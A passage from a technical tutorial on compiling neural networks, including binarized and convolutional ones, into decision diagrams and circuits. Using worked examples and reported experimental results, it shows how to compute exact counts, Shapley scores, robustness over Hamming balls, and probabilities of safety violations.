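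For a neuron, the algorithm works as follows. (Chan and Darwiche keep track of the total so far instead of the remaining threshold, which comes to the same thing.)

1. Create the two sinks. With no inputs left the sum is 0, so the 1-sink gets the interval of all thresholds up to 0, and the 0-sink gets all thresholds above 0.
2. Start at the first input with the neuron's own threshold. For each value of the input, work out the new threshold, and search the existing nodes at the next depth for one whose interval contains it.
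3. If there is one, link to it. If not, build a new node there by repeating step 2 for the next input.
4. Once a node has both its children, work out its interval. A threshold t belongs to it if t is in the interval of the 0-child and t − w is in the interval of the 1-child, where w is the weight of the input. Store the node with this interval.

With the order A, B, C, the real-weighted neuron gives six decision nodes:

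| Node | Function | Thresholds that reach it | Equivalence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests C, after A = B = 0 | false | 0.52 | above 0 |
| Tests C, after exactly one of A and B | NOT C | −0.43 and −0.63 | above −1.05, up to 0 |
| Tests C, after A = B = 1 | true | −1.58 | up to −1.05 |
| Tests B, after A = 0 | B AND NOT C | 0.52 | above 0, up to 0.95 |
| Tests B, after A = 1 | B OR NOT C | −0.63 | above −1.05, up to −0.10 |
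| Tests A | at least two of A, B and NOT C | 0.52 | above 0.10, up to 0.95 |

Reduction deletes the first and third nodes, which compute constants, and the other four form the OBDD of h1. The real-weighted neuron and h1 therefore have the same output for every input. The last interval also shows how far the neuron's threshold could move from 0.52 without changing any output.

*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extends the idea to Bayesian networks in general, where one piece of evidence can depend on another.

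### The bound, and why real diagrams are smaller

The number of nodes at each depth has two upper limits. After k inputs there are only 2ᵏ paths, so there are at most 2ᵏ nodes. The remaining n − k inputs have at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different weighted sums, which divide the possible thresholds into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 intervals, with one node for each. The first limit is lower in roughly the top half of the diagram and the second is lower in the rest, so the whole diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes. Finding the right interval by binary search takes up to about n steps, so the running time is O(n·2^(n/2)).

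For three inputs, the limits add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 nodes. The run above reached this maximum, with six decision nodes and two sinks. For 50 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 34 million, while the truth table has about 10¹⁵ rows.

*Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, by Chubarian and Turán, credits the same size bound to earlier work on threshold functions by Hosaka and colleagues. No exact method can avoid exponential growth altogether, because some threshold functions have no small OBDD (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025, *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*).

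Chan and Darwiche compared the bound with the sizes of the diagrams they compiled for 100 random classifiers with 30 binary inputs. The bound is 98,317 nodes. The diagrams averaged 66,160 nodes with random variable orders, and about 50,100 when they sorted the inputs by how much each one could affect the total. It made almost no difference whether the most influential inputs came first or last.

Classifiers learned from real data fell further below the bound, though these figures are for the best of 102 orders:

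| Dataset | Attributes | Possible inputs | Bound on nodes | Smallest diagram found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 43,638 |

A diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build. Chan and Darwiche attribute the small sizes to the many probabilities of 0 and 1 in the learned classifiers. Evidence that is impossible for one class has infinite weight, so it settles the decision and ends the path. In an ordinary neuron, a path similarly ends once the remaining weights are too small to change the output.

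Another reason is that many different thresholds can fall in the same interval. In the condition 33·x₁ + 35·x₂ + 39·x₃ + 47·x₄ ≤ 62, the sum is different for each of the 16 input assignments. But no single weight exceeds 62 and any two add up to more than 62, so the condition holds exactly when at most one input is 1. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a family that includes this example as a small case. (A pseudo-Boolean constraint is an inequality on a weighted sum of 0/1 variables, so it is the same thing as a neuron.) A method that shares nodes only when the thresholds are equal can produce exponentially large diagrams for this family, while the reduced OBDDs grow only quadratically.

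Abío and colleagues also prove that the interval method is fast whenever the resulting OBDD is small. Their version goes straight to a sink once the remaining inputs can't affect the output, never creates a node with two identical children, and takes O(n·m·log m) time, where m is the size of the finished OBDD. Building a diagram by repeated apply has no such guarantee, since the intermediate diagrams can be much larger than the final one.

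### Integer weights and the threshold table

If the weights and the threshold T are all integers, every remaining threshold is an integer between −W and W, where W = |T| + Σ|wᵢ| is the neuron's aggregate weight. We can make a table with a row for each input and a column for each possible threshold, and fill it in from the bottom. Each cell represents a node whose two children are in the row below. The child for input value 0 is in the same column, and the child for value 1 is wᵢ columns to the left (or |wᵢ| columns to the right if wᵢ is negative).

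Shi and colleagues use this construction to prove that the neuron has an OBDD with O(nW) nodes, which takes O(nW) time to build. They note that the result was already known. Chubarian and Turán call this diagram the "standard OBDD" for a threshold function.

For h1 the weights are 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold is 1, so W = 4. The full table would run from −4 to 4, but starting from 1, the remaining threshold can never leave the range from −1 to 2:

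| Next input | Threshold −1 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | true | A OR B OR NOT C | **at least two of A, B, NOT C** | A AND B AND NOT C |
| B | true | **B OR NOT C** | **B AND NOT C** | false |
| C | true | **NOT C** | false | false |
| none | true | true | false | false |

A cell in the bottom row is true when its threshold is 0 or less. The cell for input B with threshold 1 illustrates the other rows. If B is 0, the threshold stays at 1, and the cell for that threshold in the row below is "false". If B is 1, the threshold drops to 0, and the cell for that threshold is NOT C. The cell for B is therefore B AND NOT C.

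The cell for input A and threshold 1 represents the neuron h1. If we follow its edges down and leave out the constant cells, we reach only the four cells in bold, which are the decision nodes of its OBDD. The other cells in the top row, which need no extra computation, represent the functions that h1 would compute with a different bias.

The bound O(nW) is polynomial in W, the magnitude of the weights, but exponential in the number of digits used to write them. Adding one decimal digit to each weight makes the neuron's description only slightly longer but makes W about ten times larger. Algorithms with this kind of running time are called pseudo-polynomial.

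For a neuron with 256 inputs and two-digit weights, W is at most 25,443, so nW is about 6.5 million. With five-digit weights, nW can reach 6.6 billion. Both are far smaller than 2¹²⁸, or about 10³⁸, the scale of the general bound for 256 inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the integer method can compile neurons with hundreds of inputs, whereas earlier work with the Chan–Darwiche algorithm handled only dozens.

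A large W doesn't necessarily mean a large OBDD, though. If we multiply the real-weighted version of h1 by 100, its weights become 115, 95 and −105 with threshold 52, and W rises from 4 to 367. The table is about 90 times wider, but the OBDD has the same four nodes after reduction.

### Neurons with weights of ±1

In a binarized neural network, each neuron computes a cardinality constraint, "at least k of these n literals are true". The remaining threshold is the number of true literals still needed, and the diagram is a grid in which each true literal moves the path down one row and each false literal moves it one column to the right. The output is 1 as soon as k literals are true, and 0 as soon as n − k + 1 are false.

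The grid therefore has k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Zhang and colleagues fill it in from the last row upwards and from right to left, so that both children of a node exist before the node is created. The running time and the number of nodes are both O((n − k)·k). If a literal is negated, they swap the two edges of its node.

The neuron h1 requires at least two of three literals, so its grid has 2 × 2 = 4 nodes, as before. With 256 inputs, the largest possible grid has 128 × 129 = 16,512 nodes. The variable order doesn't affect the grid's size, because the neuron's output depends only on the number of true literals. A single binarized neuron is therefore easy to compile even with hundreds of inputs.

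### Rounding real weights

Trained weights are usually real numbers, so using the table requires converting them to integers first. Shi and colleagues multiply the weights and threshold by a constant and drop the digits after the decimal point. A larger constant keeps more digits and gives a larger W.

The precision needed depends on the neuron. Multiplying the real-weighted version of h1 by 10 gives 11·A + 9·B − 10·C ≥ 5, which is the same function. Dropping the decimals without multiplying first gives A − C ≥ 0, which ignores B and produces the wrong output on two of the eight inputs. Rounding to the nearest whole number works here, since it gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which is also the same function.

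Shi and colleagues tested the trade-off on a single neuron with 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16×16 black-and-white image. They trained it to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, starting from ten random seeds. Average accuracy on test images was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The number of OBDD nodes grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. The pattern was similar when they averaged over all 45 pairs of handwritten digits.

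This is good evidence that a usable classifier of this kind doesn't need precise weights, but weaker evidence that the rounded neuron can stand in for the original in verification. The test images are only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, and two neurons with the same test accuracy can disagree on many of the others. A probability computed from the OBDD is exact for the rounded neuron, so it applies without qualification only if that neuron is the one in use.

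Chubarian and Turán also start from the table, and shrink it into an approximate OBDD that disagrees with the original neuron with probability at most ε, for any chosen ε. The OBDD's probability of outputting 1 is therefore within ε of the neuron's. The method relies on the fact that a higher running total in the table never makes an output of 1 less likely. If the inputs are independent, the OBDD's size is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of digits in the weights, and 1/ε. The result is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

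### Learning the diagram by boosting

Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, treat the neuron's complete truth table as training data and learn a diagram that classifies every row correctly, without tracking thresholds. Their method adapts boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Here the weak classifiers are the individual inputs and their negations.

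The diagram grows one layer at a time, in two steps:

- **Split.** The algorithm picks the input that best predicts the neuron's output, giving more weight to rows that reach nodes with mixed outputs. Every node in the bottom layer then tests this input and gets two children.
- **Merge.** A child becomes a sink if all the rows that reach it have the same output. The algorithm merges the other children into groups in which the proportion of rows with output 1 is similar.

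The procedure stops when the error is below 1/2ⁿ. At that point no row of the truth table is wrong, so the result is exactly equivalent to the neuron. No one has to choose a variable order.

Merging nodes with similar proportions can bring together rows that need different treatment later, so the algorithm may have to test the same input again further down. The result is an "aligned" decision diagram, in which all nodes at the same depth test the same input. An input can appear at several depths, so the diagram is not an OBDD, and we can't compute probabilities in a single pass because a repeated test isn't independent of the first. Tang and colleagues convert these diagrams into ordinary logic circuits, which need further compilation before they support counting.

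The guaranteed size is O((n/ρ⁴)·(n + ln(1/ρ))), where ρ is the neuron's margin. To find the margin, we write the inputs as ±1, take the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold, and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights. If several sets of weights give the same function, ρ is the largest of their margins. For h1 the margin is 1/3.

This guarantee is sometimes worse than the older ones. A neuron that takes a majority vote of n inputs, with n odd, has a margin of 1/n, so its bound grows as n⁶, while its grid has only about n²/4 nodes. The running time is proportional to 2ⁿ because the algorithm goes through the whole truth table. This makes the algorithm impractical for the neuron with 256 inputs, but not for one that looks at a 3×3 patch of an image, which has 9 inputs and a truth table of only 512 rows.

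Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten small convolutional networks that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with filters of 3×3 and 2×2 pixels. They built a circuit for each network and used it to find how many pixels must be flipped to change the output on sample images. For comparison, they built circuits with the Chan–Darwiche algorithm, choosing the smallest OBDD from 100 random variable orders, and with the 2002 boosting method of Mansour and McAllester, on which their method is based.

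| Method for compiling neurons | Average gates per network | Average time for the robustness check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | 3,226 | 82 minutes |
| Mansour and McAllester | 4,283 | 128 minutes |
| Chan–Darwiche, best of 100 orders | 5,093 | 107 minutes |

The new method gave the smallest circuit and the fastest check for all ten networks. On average, its circuits had 37% fewer gates than those from the Chan–Darwiche algorithm, and the check took 23% less time. Accuracy fell before compilation, from 99.73% to 99.22% in the reported network, when step functions replaced the smooth activations.

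They also tried the integer table with two to four digits of precision. Those circuits had between 37,000 and 58,000 gates, and the checks took over ten hours. The gate counts are surprising because a reduced OBDD depends only on the function and the variable order, so close approximations of the same neurons should not need ten times as many gates. The most likely explanation is that they put the tables into the circuits without reducing them. If so, the comparison reflects the lack of reduction more than any weakness of integer weights.

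Compressed, trimmed SDDs are unique for a given vtree, so equivalent circuits compile to the same SDD regardless of their size. Tang and colleagues expect smaller circuits to lead to smaller SDDs, but this does not hold when the vtree is fixed. A smaller circuit can still make the SDD quicker to build, since it leaves fewer gates for apply to combine.

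## Compiling a whole network

The variables of a neuron's diagram are that neuron's inputs. For a neuron in the first layer, these are the network's inputs. The output neuron of the example network computes h1 AND h2, so its diagram has the variables h1 and h2. Replacing those variables with the circuits of the two hidden neurons gives a single circuit from A, B and C to y. This circuit is correct on all eight inputs, and building it takes almost no work once the neurons have their circuits.

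We usually can't count satisfying assignments directly on such a circuit. The AND gate that joins h1 and h2 isn't decomposable, because h1 and h2 share B and C. In a fully connected layer every neuron has the same inputs, so almost any AND gate that combines two neurons has this problem.

### Combining neurons with apply

Shi and colleagues restore decomposability by compiling the circuit one gate at a time:

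1. Choose a vtree over the network's inputs, and make an SDD for each input.
2. Move through the circuit from the inputs to the output. At each gate, use apply or negation to turn the SDDs of the gate's inputs into an SDD for its output.
3. Keep the SDD of the last gate, which represents the whole network.

*Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version that used the Chan–Darwiche algorithm for the neurons.

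We build the gates of a deeper neuron from its own OBDD. Each decision node on a hidden neuron h becomes two ANDs and an OR, and we replace h with its finished diagram over the network's inputs. If a binarized neuron needs at least 7 of 13 literals to be true, its OBDD is a grid of 49 decision nodes. Compiling it therefore takes up to about 150 apply operations, any of which can enlarge the diagram.

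The output neuron of the example needs only one AND. Apply has already produced y from two SDDs, and it works similarly on OBDDs. With the order A, B, C, it moves down the diagrams for h1 and h2 together:

| Row | Part of h1 | Part of h2 | Test | If 0 | If 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | h1 | B OR C | A | row 2 | row 3 |
| 2 | B AND NOT C | B OR C | B | false AND C = false | NOT C AND true = NOT C |
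| 3 | B OR NOT C | B OR C | B | NOT C AND C = false | true AND true = true |

The result has four decision nodes, one for each row and one that tests C. Their probabilities, from the bottom up, are 0.9 for NOT C, 0.18 for row 2, 0.2 for row 3 and 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.19 for y.

A negative weight only adds a negation. If the output neuron were 1 when h1 − h2 ≥ 1, it would compute h1 AND NOT h2, which is A AND NOT B AND NOT C. This has probability 0.36, and adding the 0.19 gives 0.55, the probability of h1, as expected.

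The finished diagram agrees with the network on every possible input, unless rounding the weights has changed a neuron.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolution layer applies one small neuron, called a filter, at many positions in an image. In the network that Shi and colleagues compile, a 3×3 filter moves two pixels at a time across a 16×16 image, which gives a 7×7 grid of outputs. A 2×2 filter then moves across that grid in the same way to give a 3×3 grid, whose nine values are the inputs to a single output neuron. Each filter has the same weights at every position, so it needs compiling only once. The other positions use the same diagram with different variables.

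A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small window. If the values are all 0 or 1, the largest is 1 whenever at least one of them is 1, so max-pooling is an OR. Pooling h1 and h2 would give h1 OR h2, which is 1 with probability 0.55 + 0.28 − 0.19 = 0.64. Shi and colleagues left pooling out of their experiments because the two convolutions had already shrunk the image enough.

Convolution also reduces the overlap between neurons' inputs. Each of the nine values in the last grid depends on a 5×5 block of pixels, and side-by-side blocks share only one row or column. (The blocks cover 13×13 pixels, so the network ignores the three rightmost columns and three bottom rows.) The output neuron therefore combines functions with few variables in common. This is probably a large part of why these networks have SDDs of only a few hundred to a few thousand nodes, despite having 256 inputs.

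### One formula with a variable for each neuron

We can also leave the work to a general-purpose compiler. Many compilers take a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first exact translation of a BNN into a Boolean formula, so that SAT solvers could verify it. In this kind of encoding, each neuron has its own variable, and clauses force the variable to equal the neuron's output. The example network needs twelve clauses:

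| Neuron | Clauses |
| --- | --- |
| h1: at least two of A, B, NOT C | (NOT h1 OR A OR B), (NOT h1 OR A OR NOT C), (NOT h1 OR B OR NOT C), (h1 OR NOT A OR NOT B), (h1 OR NOT A OR C), (h1 OR NOT B OR C) |
| h2: B OR C | (NOT h2 OR B OR C), (h2 OR NOT B), (h2 OR NOT C) |
| y: h1 AND h2 | (NOT y OR h1), (NOT y OR h2), (y OR NOT h1 OR NOT h2) |

The formula has six variables but only eight satisfying assignments, one for each setting of A, B and C, because the inputs determine the values of h1, h2 and y. Adding the clause "y" leaves three assignments, so the network's model count is three. For a weighted count, A, B and C keep their probabilities and both values of each neuron variable get a weight of 1, which again gives a total of 0.19.

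Writing out a neuron like this is impractical when it has many inputs. "At least 7 of 13" would take 1,716 clauses for each direction of the equivalence. Practical encodings add variables that keep a running total. According to *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019), the formula then grows in proportion to the number of neurons times the square of their thresholds. A BNN with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs became a formula with 10,664 variables and 41,553 clauses, which a preprocessor reduced to 3,438 variables and 23,254 clauses.

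That preprocessor preserves the relation between inputs and outputs, which is enough for SAT solving. Counting also requires each input to keep exactly one satisfying assignment, so a step that is safe for SAT can still make the count wrong.

The encoding itself is quick, and the difficulty moves to whatever program has to count or compile the formula.

### A compiled network for Shapley scores

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, used CNF and SDDs to explain a BNN's outputs. A Shapley score measures how much one input's value contributed to the output in a particular case. For an input F of a network f with n inputs, it is

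Score(F) = Σ |s|!·(n − |s| − 1)!/n! × [E(f | s and F) − E(f | s)],

summed over every set s of the other inputs. E(f | s) is the average output when the inputs in s have their actual values and the rest are random.

When all inputs are equally likely, the average output of the example network is 3/8. For the input A = B = C = 1, the output is 1, and the scores are 7/24 for A, 10/24 for B and −2/24 for C. These add up to 5/8, the difference between the output and the average. C has a negative score because C = 1 makes an output of 1 less likely.

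Each average is a probability we can compute in one pass over a compiled diagram, but the number of sets s doubles with every extra input. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the scores on a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

Bertossi and León avoid neuron variables because they want a circuit over the inputs alone. They build a formula for each first-layer neuron, simplify it with a SAT solver, and substitute it into the formulas of the next layer. The result is one CNF formula over the network's inputs. They compile it into an SDD, then convert the SDD into a smooth circuit whose gates have at most two inputs.

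Their network predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. It has 13 binary inputs, 13 hidden neurons and one output.

| Step | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network to CNF | 2,391 clauses | 1.3 hours |
| CNF to final circuit | 18,671 nodes | 0.83 seconds |
| Scores for 100 cases, from the circuit | – | 4.2 minutes |
| Scores for 100 cases, from the network's outputs | – | 7.7 hours |

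The circuit computed the scores about 110 times faster, or between five and six times faster including compilation. Both methods gave exactly the same scores.

The speed-up is real, but a network with 13 binary inputs has only 8,192 possible input combinations. The circuit has more than twice as many nodes as the truth table has rows, and a computer can fill in that table almost instantly and build a diagram from it. The 1.3 hours are therefore due to this particular method and don't show that the function is complicated.

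The slow step may also have been unnecessary. Bertossi and León avoid neuron variables partly because removing them from a finished circuit could destroy determinism. Removing extra variables can do this in general, but not if the inputs determine their values, as in the twelve clauses above, and the circuit has no dead branches. If removing such a variable made two branches of an OR gate overlap, some input would already have had two satisfying assignments, which is impossible when the inputs determine the variable's value.

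Verification methods, as well as compilation, can now compute exact scores for networks with too many possible inputs to list. *Verified SHAP* uses them to compute lower and upper bounds that tighten until they meet, and reports scaling to search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could handle.

### Compiling only a region of inputs

Often we only need to know how a network behaves near a particular input. The usual region is a Hamming ball, which contains every input that differs from that one in at most r bits. Membership in the ball is a cardinality constraint, so the ball has a small OBDD.

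For the example network, take the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 and r = 1. The region has four inputs:

| A | B | C | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So one of the three flips changes the output. In this region y equals B, so a diagram with one decision node is exact, but a diagram that is exact on all inputs needs at least three. The one-node diagram is wrong outside the region, at A = 0, B = C = 1, where B is 1 and y is 0.

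A diagram for a region guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. To count the satisfying inputs inside the region, we have to AND the function with the region's diagram. The function B, for example, has four satisfying inputs, but only three are in the region.

### Learning a diagram from its mistakes

Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi developed a way to compile a region by starting with a very simple OBDD as a guess and correcting it until it matches the network throughout the region, without combining diagrams of neurons. Their method adapts Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query finds the correct output for one input, which here only requires running the network. An equivalence query checks whether the guess is right everywhere and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

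A SAT solver handles the equivalence queries:

1. Encode the network, the region and the current OBDD as CNF formulas.
2. Search for an input in the region on which the network and the OBDD disagree.
3. If there is one, use membership queries to find a node that wrongly merges two cases, split the node, and return to step 1.
4. If there is none, the OBDD is exact on the region.

If the guess for the example network is B and the region is the one above, the search finds no counterexample and the algorithm stops. Over all eight inputs, it would find the counterexample A = 0, B = C = 1, and the diagram would have to grow. We can also start with a small region and use its OBDD as the first guess for a larger one.

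An OBDD with n nodes over m variables takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log m membership queries. Shih tested the method on a fully connected BNN with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons, and on a convolutional network with 256 inputs. Both tell a handwritten 0 from an 8. The regions surround an image of a 0, an image of an 8, or a smiley face, which neither network had trained on. These are some of the largest that finished within the one-hour limit:

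| Network | Center of region | r | Images in region | OBDD nodes | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNN, 64 inputs | 0 | 7 | 704 million | 2,202 | 36 minutes |
| BNN, 64 inputs | smile | 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 56 minutes |
| Convolutional, 256 inputs | 0 | 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 8 minutes |
| Convolutional, 256 inputs | 8 | 6 | 378 billion | 3,345 | 58 minutes |
| Convolutional, 256 inputs | smile | 5 | 9 billion | 3,269 | 28 minutes |

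The convolutional network's diagrams give exact failure counts over regions too large to search one image at a time. For example, the network classifies 20,413,779 (about 0.005%) of the 378 billion images near the 0 as an 8.

The results for the BNN are less impressive. A program that ran this small network on a million images per second would process the 704 million images in about 12 minutes and the smile's region in under a second. The formula for membership queries allows about 219 million runs of the network for the smile, whose region contains fewer than 700,000 images. Compiling an OBDD was a slow way to count these images, though the OBDD is still convenient for later questions.

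Shih suggests that the smile was harder because networks behave less regularly around images unlike their training data. That seems plausible, but the evidence is only one image.

### BDD4BNN: composing whole layers

Zhang and colleagues compile a region directly from the structure of the BNN. Their tool, BDD4BNN, treats the network as a series of blocks, each of which is a layer with its normalization and step activations. It works as follows:

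1. **Region.** Build an OBDD for the region.
2. **Block.** Turn each neuron in the block into a cardinality constraint, and build an OBDD which says that the neuron's output variable equals that constraint. AND these together to get the relation between the block's inputs and outputs.
3. **Propagation.** Work out which outputs of the block can actually occur for inputs in the region, and restrict the next block to those.
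4. **Composition.** AND the relation for the blocks so far with the relation for the next block, then remove the variables between them. To remove a variable h from a function, take the OR of the function with h = 0 and the function with h = 1.
5. **Output.** Build a separate OBDD for each class. A class wins if it beats every other class, and each of these comparisons is another cardinality constraint, so a class in a ten-class network has nine.

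Removing h1 and h2 is safe here for the same reason as before, since each input determines their values.

The region in the example shows how propagation helps. It contains the inputs for which at least two of A, B and NOT C are true, which is the definition of h1. So h1 is always 1 there, and only two of the four settings of h1 and h2 can occur. The output block then depends only on h2.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, measured the effect of propagation in an extended version of the tool. On two networks with 100 inputs, regions with r = 2 took at most about two seconds with propagation. Without it, every run exceeded the limit of eight hours or 256 GB of memory. Combining the neurons of a block by repeated halving, instead of adding one neuron at a time, also made compilation two to four times faster.

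In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues compiled regions around ten handwritten digits for each of eight networks. All 80 cases succeeded for every r up to 4, then 75 succeeded at r = 5 and 48 at r = 6. The largest network had 784 inputs, four internal blocks and 200 hidden neurons. Here are five of the networks, with average times:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Time at r = 4 | Images at r = 6 | Time at r = 6 | Solved at r = 6 |
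| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 10 | 0.1 seconds | 83 million | 3 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 45 seconds | 1.3 billion | 3.5 hours | 9 of 10 |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 24 minutes | 1.3 billion | – | 0 of 10 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 7 seconds | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 17 seconds | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 hours | 9 of 10 |

The networks with 784 inputs were easier to compile than some with 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer matters most. Having more inputs may even help, because flipping a few inputs changes a sum of 784 terms relatively little. If most first-layer neurons are far from their thresholds, they keep the same output throughout the region, and propagation leaves few cases for the later layers.

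BDD4BNN also beat the approximate counter of Baluta and colleagues, which was set to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% confidence. The comparison covered four networks, with ten images each and a radius r of 2, 3 or 4. BDD4BNN solved all 120 cases and the approximate counter solved 115. On those 115, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster on average, depending on the network and radius.

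For a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the advantage fell from 416 times at r = 2 to 40 times at r = 3 and 5 times at r = 4. The other two 100-input networks showed similar declines, so the approximate counter might have caught up in larger regions. But for the 784-input network, the advantage grew from 693 to 1,250 times.

With 100 inputs, only 4.1 million images are within four flips, so a program that listed them and checked a million per second would need about four seconds. Both tools were slower than that on all three 100-input networks at r = 4. With 784 inputs, the same program would take more than four hours at r = 4 and about ten years at r = 6. On the network with 30 neurons in its first layer, BDD4BNN took seconds at r = 4 and minutes at r = 6, and for eight of the ten digits it proved that the network classifies every image within six flips correctly.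 The strongest evidence for the method therefore comes from its largest inputs.

Compiling BNNs over all inputs is much harder. BDD4BNN compiled a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, but it needed three hours and about 153 million nodes. It timed out on a network with 64 inputs and a single hidden layer of 10 neurons. The 2023 version cut the three hours to under two minutes by running 39 processes in parallel, but it still couldn't compile the 64-input network within eight hours.

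Shih did compile a convolutional network with 64 inputs over all possible images. That network had two classes rather than ten, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits Shih's observation that fully connected networks were harder to compile than convolutional ones.

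## Computing the probability of a safety violation

A compiled network gives the probability that its output is 1, but a safety requirement usually concerns a combination of inputs and outputs. Suppose that, in the example network, y = 1 means "proceed" and C = 1 means "hazard present". The network should not proceed when there is a hazard, so the unsafe condition is y AND C.

To find how often an unsafe condition occurs:

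1. Write the condition as a Boolean formula over the network's inputs and outputs.
2. Use apply to combine the formula with the network's diagram. (A network with several outputs has one diagram for each.)
3. Put the input probabilities at the leaves and evaluate the result from the bottom up.

Safety conditions often involve only a few variables and therefore have small diagrams, so the second step tends to take little computation compared with compiling the network.

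The OBDD for y with the order A, B, C has four decision nodes. If A is 0, y requires B AND NOT C, and if A is 1, it requires only B. ANDing this with C makes the A = 0 branch false and adds a test of C to the other branch. Three nodes are left:

| Node | If 0 | If 1 | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests C | false | true | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Tests B | false | node for C | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
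| Tests A | false | node for B | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.01 |

So P(y AND C) = 0.01. Dividing by P(C) = 0.1 gives P(y | C) = 0.1, the probability that the network proceeds given that a hazard is present.

Both numbers are useful because a low probability of violation, P(y AND C), can mean either that the network handles hazards well or only that hazards are rare. If hazards were a hundred times rarer, P(y AND C) would fall to 0.0001, but P(y | C) would still be 0.1.

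Other requirements work the same way:

| Requirement | Unsafe condition | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't proceed when there is a hazard | y AND C | 0.01 |
| Proceed whenever B is 1 and there is no hazard | B AND NOT C AND NOT y | 0 |
| A new hazard never turns "stop" into "proceed" | y is 0 with C = 0, but 1 with C = 1 | 0 |

The last condition compares the network with C fixed to 0, where it computes B, to the network with C fixed to 1, where it computes A AND B. No input makes A AND B true and B false. In the last two rows the diagram reduces to "false", so the network meets these requirements on every input, and the probability of a violation is zero under any input distribution.

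### Why the result is exact

Let V(g) be the number that the evaluation assigns to gate g. We show by induction, from the leaves upwards, that V(g) is the probability that g is true. For a literal, this holds by definition. If it holds for the inputs of a gate, it also holds for the gate, because decomposability makes the product correct at an AND gate and determinism makes the sum correct at an OR gate. The claim therefore holds for all gates, including the last one. The proof uses the independence of the variables only at AND gates.

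In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) proved the same rules in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. They also included a rule for negation, 1 − V(g).

### What further questions cost

**Conditional probabilities.** We can condition on an input using the same diagram. To condition on C being true, we set P(C) to 1 and evaluate the diagram for y again, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This works because the inputs are independent, so conditioning on C doesn't change the distribution of A and B.

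If we compute P(y AND C) from the same diagram by leaving the weight of C at 0.1 and setting the weight of NOT C to 0, we get 0.1 instead of 0.01, because the path with A = B = 1 never tests C and so leaves out its weight. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (Bryant, 2025) lists three remedies: having the two weights of each variable add up to 1, making the circuit smooth, or rescaling the weights and correcting the total afterwards.

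We can also condition on the output. The probability that a hazard is present when the network proceeds is P(C | y) = 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053.

**All inputs at once.** One upward pass and one downward pass give the conditional probabilities for every input. In an OBDD, the downward pass finds the probability that a random input reaches each node. It starts with 1 at the top and multiplies by the probability of each edge on the way down. For each variable, we then take the nodes that test it and add up

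(probability of reaching the node) × (value of its 1-child − value of its 0-child).

The total, D, is the slope of P(y) as a function of that variable's probability p. As Manginas and colleagues point out, the circuit computes a polynomial that is linear in each input probability separately, so this slope stays the same as p changes. Therefore

P(y | x = 1) = P(y) + (1 − p)·D, and P(x = 1 | y) = p·P(y | x = 1)/P(y).

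For the example network:

| Input | p | D | P(y given input = 1) | P(input = 1 given y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.053 |

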